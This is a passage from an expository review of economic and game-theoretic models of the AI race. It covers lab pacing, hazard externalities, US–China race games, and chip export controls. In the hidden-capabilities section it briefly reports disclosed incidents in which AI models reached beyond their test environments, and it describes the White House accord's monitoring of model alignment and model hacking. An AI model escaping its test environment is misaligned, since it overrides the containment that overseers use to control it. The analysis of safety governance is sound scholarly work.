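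The results are less clear-cut if firms can base their choices on the whole history of the race. Low hazards still rule out permanent pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh need firms to discount the future heavily to prove that constant racing is the only outcome. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 260% a year. In the middle region, there can also be an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development, and both prefer this to pacing.

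### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop a model internally and deploy it only after a fixed delay, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that races secretly can build a lead throughout the delay, before its rival reacts, and the rival can never close that lead if both race from then on.

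If the hazard is below the lower cut-off, joint pacing fails at any lag. If it is always below the upper cut-off but high enough for pacing to be worth more, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. With the example's numbers, that maximum is about 3.6 years at a hazard of 20% and eight months at 12%. If the effective hazard is above the upper cut-off, pacing can hold at any lag, because a firm would rather stay on the threshold whatever its rival does.

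Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Their extension assumes that an AI model causes no risk until the firm deploys it, which is doubtful because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If undeployed models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret puts itself at risk sooner, which should make secret racing somewhat less attractive than in their analysis.

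### Three labs and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how fast the actual AI industry would go, whereas Fudenberg and Koh only analyze when firms would race. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses once what share x of its computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

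A higher research share shortens the lab's takeoff period, which lasts T(x) months, and increases the danger, because safety researchers have less time to learn before each new level of capability. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard H, the sum of the monthly hazards over the period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Each lab maximises the product of three terms:

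exp(−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃)/3) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, which would destroy all three. The next is the discount for waiting until the lab's own finish. The last is what the lab is worth at the end: B in any case, plus a prize Π for commercial leadership, which it wins with probability p. The odds of winning depend on who finishes when:

p = exp(−κT) / (the sum of exp(−κT) over all labs)

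The number κ measures how sensitive the contest is to speed. At 0, the winner is random and speed does not help. At a very high κ, the first lab to finish almost certainly wins. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

### The price of a month's delay

Suppose all three labs put 50% of their computing power into research. One of them considers finishing a month later.

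Gan calculates that if all the labs took a month longer, cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083, which would lower the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. This reduction in hazard is V, the "value of a month". If only one lab takes the extra month, hazard falls by a third as much, which raises every lab's chance of survival by about 2.75%. The lab that slows down counts only the benefit to itself and ignores the equal benefits to its two rivals. Gan calls this the hazard externality, because part of the risk that a lab creates by going faster falls on others.

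The delay costs the lab 0.25% in discounting, at 3% a year. It also lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%. Gan assumes a prize of 3B, so the lab's expected value at the end falls from 2B to 1.95B, or by 2.5%. The total cost is 2.75%, equal to the benefit, so the lab stays where it is. For N labs, the same reasoning gives

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half. Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle, because a lab accepts another month of delay only if V is higher than this. The hurdles are:

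- With racing, 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.
- If speed did not affect who wins the prize, κ would be 0 and the hurdle would be 0.75%.
- Under a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff, it is 0.25%. Some lab wins the prize in any case, and the rule takes every lab's losses into account, so only discounting favours speed.

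A fourth case keeps the contest but makes each lab count all the hazard it creates, which gives a hurdle of 0.25% + 7.5%/3, or 2.75%. Slower research raises safety at a diminishing rate, so a low hurdle means a very slow race:

| Case | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
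| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest for the prize depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the externality closes only 39%. Gan also reports the average, 65%.

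The common rule in the table is far stricter than any of the pacing proposals. Its research share of 0.06% is enough to finish in 69 months only because the labs' computing power still doubles every six months in the model. By then they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than their entire initial stock. Labs that had almost stopped improving their products would probably struggle to find anyone to pay for so many chips, and Gan lists this assumption among the model's limits. A common rule limited to delaying the finish by at most a year gives a research share of 7.7% and a catastrophe probability of 47%. Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15%, which would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to about 25 under the model's formula for finishing dates.

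In Gan's model, each lab's hurdle rises with the number of labs. Two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% risk, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face 81%. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues and with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and disagrees with Polborn for most values of the prize. The increase in research depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, labs may do less research, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

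Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would speed up all of them equally. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign competitors, so this is more a limiting case than a policy.

### How the labs' goal got its number

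The number that describes how strongly labs respond to the prize is κ. Gan did not measure it from anything that labs have done. It comes out of the following steps:

1. Assume that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research.
2. Calculate V at that share from the assumptions about hazard. This gives 8.25%.
3. Subtract Nr, the 0.75% that impatience and the hazard externality explain. This leaves 7.5% for the contest.
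4. Divide by N − 1, which is 2. The product of κ and π must then be 3.75%.
5. Assume that π is one half, so κ is 0.075.

The 50% share, the 18-month finish and the 75% risk are therefore inputs to the model, not predictions. The model does predict how they would change under a different rule, and that prediction can depend on the split between κ and π. Suppose the government taxes half of the winner's prize. The table shows three pairs of κ and π values that all reproduce the 50% share, and the hurdle after the tax for each pair. The research shares are rough because they are interpolated between Gan's published results.

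| Prize share π | Sensitivity κ | Hurdle before the tax | Hurdle after the tax | Research share after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 8.3% | 5.0% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 8.3% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 8.3% | 6.8% | 24% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of two, the same problem as with the two developers whose budgets were identical before the fine.

κ also depends on how dangerous the labs think AI is, because each lab's objective weighs speed against the risk it expects, which may differ from the true risk. Gan assumes they expect a 75% risk. If they instead expect 25%, V at a 50% research share is only 1.7%, and the same steps give a κ of about 0.01. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds by 1.12 instead of 2.5. The same behaviour could therefore come from labs that are very worried about AI but strongly motivated by the prize, or from labs that are less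 worried and barely respond to the prize. The estimate of κ also includes the effect of anything else that keeps research at 50%, including investors' demands, national rivalry or habit.

Most of the other inputs are judgments as well. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that the numbers describe a scenario.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
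| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same example |
| Chance of catastrophe if government caps each company's assessed risk | 40% | The same example; Gan treats it as the effect of a 12-month pause |
| Number of labs | 3 | The same example |
| Research and safety shares when racing | 50% and 5% | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the labs' total gains | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Assumed |
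| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Effect of four times the research computing | Twice the pace | Assumed |
| Speed-up of research from better AI during takeoff | Tenfold | Assumed |
| Hazard in the second half of the capability scale | 75% of the total | Assumed |
| Hazard from having a model, as opposed to training a stronger one | 50% of the total | Assumed |
| Effect of safety research on hazard; overall level of hazard; κ | – | Fitted to the values above |

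### Where the calibration holds and where it fails

Gan varies most of these inputs. In every case reported, a common rule still makes the race much slower and safer, but the size of the effect varies a good deal. If the takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and cuts the risk from 75% to 4%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In that case, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. Halving κ with everything else fixed reduces research to 8% and the risk to 49%. Doubling it raises research to the 95% limit.

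In several cases no value of κ makes labs choose a research share of 50%:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of a catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- The 12-month pause leaves a risk of more than about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having models, as opposed to training stronger ones.

The 11.8% limit on the chance of catastrophe follows from the fact that V, at a given research share, is proportional to cumulative hazard. A probability of 11.8% means a cumulative hazard of 0.126, an eleventh of the baseline's 1.39. V therefore falls from 8.25% to 0.75%, which is the amount that impatience and the hazard externality explain without any contest. At lower risks, labs would go past 50% even if speed had no effect on who wins.

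Short takeoffs fail for another reason. If the same danger is compressed into nine months, each month near dangerous systems is worse, so a lab gains more by speeding up to get through that period. With 50% research, each lab would then do better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as possible.

These failures also occur in ordinary cases. Gan cites forecasts of the takeoff period with medians between 9 and 18 months, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the model should use a higher probability than these surveys because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. Even so, a lab whose leaders privately expected a 10% risk would not behave like the labs in this model.

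When the takeoff is short, one can also keep κ at 0.075 and drop the 50% requirement. The labs then race at the 95% limit for takeoffs of 9 or 12 months. Gan defends keeping κ fixed by arguing that the market's reward for a head start need not depend on how long the takeoff lasts. This treats κ as policy-invariant, as the forecasts do.

### A prediction about the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the text, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each undertakes to put in place four layers of controls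 and audits:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that problems get fixed

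The companies also agree to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight goes.

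Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. It contains no limit on speed and no penalties, so each lab still faces the hurdle of 8.3% and still chooses 50% research. The audits might make labs spend more on safety, but in the model, they would use part of the added safety to go faster. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, research would rise to 75% and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the risk would fall to about 4%.

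In Gan's model, a voluntary promise about speed would not help much either. If one lab cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If all three promised, each would gain by breaking its promise.

Since September, the administration has taken further steps, but none addresses the speed of AI development. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force began work in October and told labs to report incidents. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them: by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls, and by 31 January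 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

This supports the premise of Gan's prediction, that the accord does not affect speed. It does not show whether labs have changed their research shares, which is what the prediction is about. Even if the shares are unchanged, that would be weak evidence for the model, because extending the past trend gives the same forecast.

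A better test would be a change for which the two models predict different effects. For example, the external auditors could start telling each company how capable its rivals' undeployed models are, which the accord does not require. In Gan's model this would change nothing, because labs choose their research share once and cannot respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it would shorten the lag before a firm notices that its rival has broken away, which could be enough to make joint pacing last at intermediate hazards.

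## Models of governments as players in the race

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Even if the accord slowed them down, the result would depend on what China did. Most models of this problem have two players, the United States and China, and treat each as a single decision-maker that either races or pauses. Their predictions depend mainly on how each country ranks four outcomes: racing alone, pausing together, racing together, and pausing alone.

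### Three rankings

In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second for China.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is best, followed by pausing together, racing together and pausing alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

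The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer to pause together.

Suppose the United States offers to pause for as long as inspectors confirm that China is pausing too. China would like to accept and then cheat, which gives it 4 if the inspectors don't catch it in time. If they do, the United States races as well and China gets 2. Keeping the agreement gives China 3. If we treat these numbers as payoffs and not just ranks, China keeps the agreement when the inspectors have at least an even chance of catching it in time. Inspections also cost money and expose secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower with this ranking. In that model, each country accepts verification only if the burden is no greater than its gain from pausing together instead of racing together, which is one point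 here.

In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, pausing together is best and racing alone comes second.

| Stag hunt | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither country wants to cheat on a partner that pauses, but each will race if it expects the other to. Pausing together and racing together are both Nash equilibria. Verification works by changing what the countries believe, so it can be imperfect. A country should pause if the chance that its rival pauses is at least

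L / (G + L)

where G is what it gains by pausing instead of racing when its rival pauses, and L is what it loses by pausing when its rival races. Both are 1 in the table, so the trust needed is 50%.

In chicken, racing together is the worst outcome, perhaps because it would lead to war.

| Chicken | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| US races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

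Verification helps least in this game. Even if inspectors catch China racing on the first day, the United States would rather keep pausing (2) than race too (1). China knows this, so an American threat to resume racing does not deter it. The agreement would need some other penalty, such as sanctions.

### The chance of doom at which the game changes

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how a single belief can turn one game into another. Winning the race with a safe AI is worth W to a country, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −W, and doom is worth −D. Whoever builds the AI causes doom with probability q. If nobody builds it, both countries get 0. When the rival pauses, racing is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is more than 0 only if

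q < W / (W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this value and a stag hunt above it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at a 10% chance of doom. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good, so the disagreement may be mostly about how bad doom would be.

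The cost of losing does not appear in the formula, as the essay notes, but it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before pausing. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and 20% likely. A country should then pause if its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 67%. With the original cost of losing and an 11% chance of doom, just above the point where the game changes, the threshold is 90%. Racing can therefore be almost as hard to escape in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma.

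### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that supporters of a race make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack first. A system strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could end democracy at home.

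They conclude that the countries are in a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with example payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. G is then 8 and L is 1, so a country should pause if its rival is at least about 11% likely to pause. If pausing together were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would be 50%, and at any value below 2 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers only illustrate a ranking of outcomes, so the 11% threshold is not evidence that trust would be easy to establish.

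In another example from the same paper, the United States builds superintelligence despite believing that it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It would hold back only if it put that chance below 10%. The country in the table, by contrast, holds back even at an 89% chance that its rival will race. The United States example leaves out the risk of provoking a war and assumes that building first fully protects the country from China.

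Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about verification for AI in general, in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI's civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

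### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each state suffers a loss of D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value, which Tan takes to be about zero. The payoffs are then

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
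- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because states deploy there even though they expect to lose.

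If I is 1, π is 80% and D is 20, the suicide region runs from a V of 1.25 to 6.25. At a V of 5, deploying first is worth −1 and coming second −4, so each state tries to be first. If D rises to 100, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25. Tan infers that a worse catastrophe deters no one and widens the range of V over which states could race at a loss. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack survives, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

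This argument leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys, which is worth 0 to both. When V is 5, that is the best outcome. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −2.5. This makes the game a stag hunt, and the states in Tan's model race because each is certain that the other will. Tan says this fairly directly: "the opponent's acceleration is the default". If a state has any doubt about that, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example, when D is 20, a state should wait if its rival is at least 60% likely to wait, and that threshold falls to 8% when D is 100.

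Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference in results to timing, since states in their model choose before the race begins, while states in Tan's model are already racing.

A state that thinks it is safer than its rival has an additional reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, then with D at 20 it prefers to deploy first at any positive V. Here the prospect of a larger catastrophe gives the state more reason to hurry, when it should encourage caution.

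Tan's prediction reverses if the loser gets enough of the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears when the second state's share reaches 44%. Alternatively, a penalty of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, on a state whose AGI proves unsafe would raise the value at which states deploy from 1.25 to 11.25, the point at which deployment benefits both countries combined. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much collateral. Tan expects verification to calm the early race, but it could cause a sprint near the end, when a state learns that its rival is about to win.

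### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control must be for selfish states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W is the winner's advantage and replaces enmity. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. A state that pauses is perfectly safe, while one that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The chance of winning follows Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, but 1/σ replaces the decisiveness m, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing while the rival pauses adds 0.15 to a state's lead. If σ is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% in a contest between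 two otherwise equal states.

For two equal states, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause regardless of the other if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. More uncertainty makes a pause easier, as luck did for closely matched states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

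When states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". With a lead of 0.2 and the values in the table's first row, this happens whenever C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. An offer of verified restraint would fail here, as in chicken, because the leader would rather keep pausing than carry out a threat to race.

I have a serious reservation about calling this a moratorium, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the race and builds a safe superintelligence. Each of two equal states therefore expects a payoff of 0.5. A real moratorium would have no winner, and a state that broke it would face no competition. If equal states also valued a real moratorium at 0.5, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. If they valued it at 0, the threshold would rise to 5.7.

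Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, AI safety summits and new government institutes as evidence that governments increasingly see C as high. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them whether a government considers a loss of control one, two or nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

### When waiting brings knowledge

In the models described so far, a state gains only safety by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state can also learn while it waits. In each period, it can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it can currently build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait for a chance to reach the next of three levels of knowledge. At the top level, it can deploy with no risk of disaster. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing (where e is enmity), and −1 for a disaster. Since e is below 1,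 every state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, although both will deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore start a race, much as a lower hazard did in Fudenberg and Koh's model. These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

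For some ranges of risk and learning speed, Stafford and colleagues also prove when nobody deploys until the technology is safe. This requires that enmity times the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race be no more than twice that version's risk of disaster. If the risk is 1% and the chance of ending the race is 10%, states wait if enmity is 0.2 or less. Somewhat above that value, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. At high enmity, a close race is safer, because in an unequal race a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning gambles on technology it barely understands. Helping the laggard catch up would then reduce the risk, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests.

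In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a related bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have an interest in keeping the bargain, but when the prize is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### The case for racing and the reply

The case that states will race is strongest if AGI gives a decisive advantage and the states do not trust each other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. Ash adds that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that loses the race to AGI cannot respond. If they are right, losing is terrible and cheating is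 hard to detect. A pause then requires a lot of trust, and verification can supply little of it, so even states that would prefer to pause together will race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply by changing the payoffs one step at a time:

| Assumption added | Pause together | Race alone | Race together | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
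| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after the first change, which lowers only the payoff when both states race. Most of the dangers the paper describes would also threaten a state that raced alone, so the change could have lowered the payoff for racing alone too. The later changes turn the game into a stag hunt.

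They doubt that a state would gain a decisive advantage, because a small lead may not be enough and a large lead is hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model or sabotage the project. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the leading state might also lose control of them, and then nobody would have the advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected a decisive advantage would still race for it.

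One rule covers most of these disagreements. If racing alone is better than pausing together, no amount of trust is enough for a pause. Otherwise, the trust needed is L / (G + L). With each model's own payoffs, the rule gives:

| Model and values | Trust needed for a pause | No amount is enough if |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 11% | Pausing together is worth less than 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final payoffs | 33% | Pausing together is worth less than 3 |
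| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, doom 20% likely and nine times as bad as winning is good | 44% | Doom is less than 10% likely |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1, C = 3 | 48% | C is below 1.6 |
| Tan, V = 5, D = 20 | 60% | V is above 6.25 |

Tan uses the same logic but predicts a race because the states have no trust in each other. Tan analyses the case where a state's rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and argue that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In July 2025 they thought that no race to AGI was under way yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the advanced models.

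## Trade models of export controls on chips

A government that does not trust its rival to pause can try to slow the rival down. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Race models can represent these restrictions only crudely, as lower capability or a higher price of computing power for one side. Trade models describe who sells to whom, how much firms earn and spend on research, and how these change when a government restricts exports.

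### Moving profit from one country to another

In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer laid the foundation for strategic trade theory. In their model, a government commits to a policy first and firms respond. A well-chosen policy can shift profit from a foreign firm to a domestic one.

In an invented example, an American and a foreign chipmaker sell identical chips in a third country. The price of a chip is 12 dollars above cost, minus one dollar for every million chips on the market. Without government help, each firm makes 4 million chips and earns 4 dollars on each, for a profit of 16 million dollars.

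Now the American government pays its firm 3 dollars for every chip it exports. The American firm expands to 6 million chips. The foreign firm expects this and cuts back to 3 million, because the extra American chips lower the price. After subtracting the cost of the subsidy, the United States earns 18 million dollars and the foreign country earns 9 million.

Without the subsidy, the American firm could not have achieved this by announcing that it would make 6 million. If the foreign firm had believed the announcement and cut back to 3 million, the American firm would have earned the most by making only 4.5 million. The subsidy makes 6 million the American firm's most profitable output, so the foreign firm has reason to believe it will make that many.

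| Subsidy per chip | American output | Foreign output | American gain after subsidy | Foreign gain after subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 4 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| $3, United States only | 6 million | 3 million | $18 million | $9 million |
| $6, United States only | 8 million | 2 million | $16 million | $4 million |
| $2.40, both countries | 4.8 million | 4.8 million | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |

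A government that cares only about its own country's income should choose the 3-dollar subsidy, while one that values a dollar of foreign losses as highly as a dollar earned at home should choose the 6-dollar subsidy. The larger subsidy cuts the foreign firm's profit from 9 million to 4 million dollars, but the home country loses the entire gain it would have made from the smaller one.

In the last row, the foreign government subsidises its firm too. Each subsidy is the best response to the other, but both countries are worse off than with no subsidies. A forecaster who treated the foreign government as passive would predict that the United States gains when it actually loses. The same assumption matters in models fitted to real trade data. *Trade Wars and Industrial Policy Competitions* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2023) finds that the United States gains from the Trump administration's tariffs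 if China does not retaliate.

The best policy also depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if firms set prices instead of quantities, a government usually does better by taxing exports. The tax leads the domestic firm to charge more, the foreign rival raises its price in response, and the taxing country gains at the customers' expense.

### When the rival is the customer

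In the example, the customers live in a third country, so a subsidy both earns money and hurts the rival. By contrast, each chip sale to China brings income to the United States but also strengthens its rival.

Suppose a year's chip sales raise American income by 1 billion dollars and Chinese income by 2 billion. If the American government counts each dollar of Chinese gain as a loss of w dollars, the sales are worth 1 − 2w billion dollars to it. With the same chips, firms and prices, it should promote the sales if w is below one half and block them if w is above one half.

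Blocking sales may also fail to weaken the rival. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) assumes that governments care about the gap between their own firms' profits and foreign firms' profits, while firms care only about their own profits. Park based the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on selling chipmaking materials to South Korea, and argues that such a ban brings new suppliers into the market.

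In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company pays an American supplier 10 million dollars a year for a part and earns 15 million a year from the products that contain it. For a one-time cost of 40 million, it could help a second supplier produce the part for 8 million a year, but it has not done so because recovering the money would take 20 years. Then Washington bans the part for three years. The company stands to lose 45 million, so it pays for the second supplier. When the ban ends, that money is already spent, and the American supplier can win its customer back only by charging 8 million a year or less. Park concludes that a ban of this kind works only with almost full cooperation from everyone who could supply the target.

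### Two links between trade and technology

*Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) tries to measure both how much the United States earns from chip exports and how much China learns from them. Its model covers 17 economies plus the rest of the world, each with 23 sectors, and trade affects technology in two ways.

In the model, a firm that loses customers does less research, because profits are a fixed fraction of sales and in the long run firms spend an amount equal to their profits on research. In the sector that includes chips, "computer, electronic and optical equipment", that spending is about 16% of sales. Returns to research diminish only slightly, so 10% more researchers produce about 9% more new knowledge.

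The other link is diffusion, the spread of knowledge through traded goods. The knowledge that Chinese machinery makers gain from American computing firms, for example, is proportional to

(share of their inputs that comes from American computing)^ν × (new knowledge in American computing)

If the elasticity of diffusion, ν, were 0, knowledge would spread just as well without trade. Halving the share of American inputs cuts the flow of knowledge by 19% if ν is 0.3 and by 29% if ν is 0.5.

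An American export control then has three effects. Chinese firms buy fewer American goods and learn less from them. American firms lose sales and do less research, which also leaves less for others to learn. Chinese firms face less competition at home, sell more and do more research. Ma and colleagues prove that in a simplified world of two identical countries, a small export tax lowers technology in both, because the other country's extra research does not make up for the lost knowledge. The country that imposes the tax still gains because it collects the revenue, but it gains less than the other country loses.

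### Estimating how far knowledge follows goods

Ma and colleagues estimate ν from patent citations. When a Chinese patent cites an American one, they take it as a sign that knowledge has moved. They then compare the number of citations between countries and sectors with the trade between them.

A simple comparison could mislead, because cause and effect may run the other way. A country that learns quickly from abroad grows faster and may trade more as a result. Ma and colleagues therefore need changes in trade that have some other cause. They construct two measures of such changes, which statisticians call instruments:

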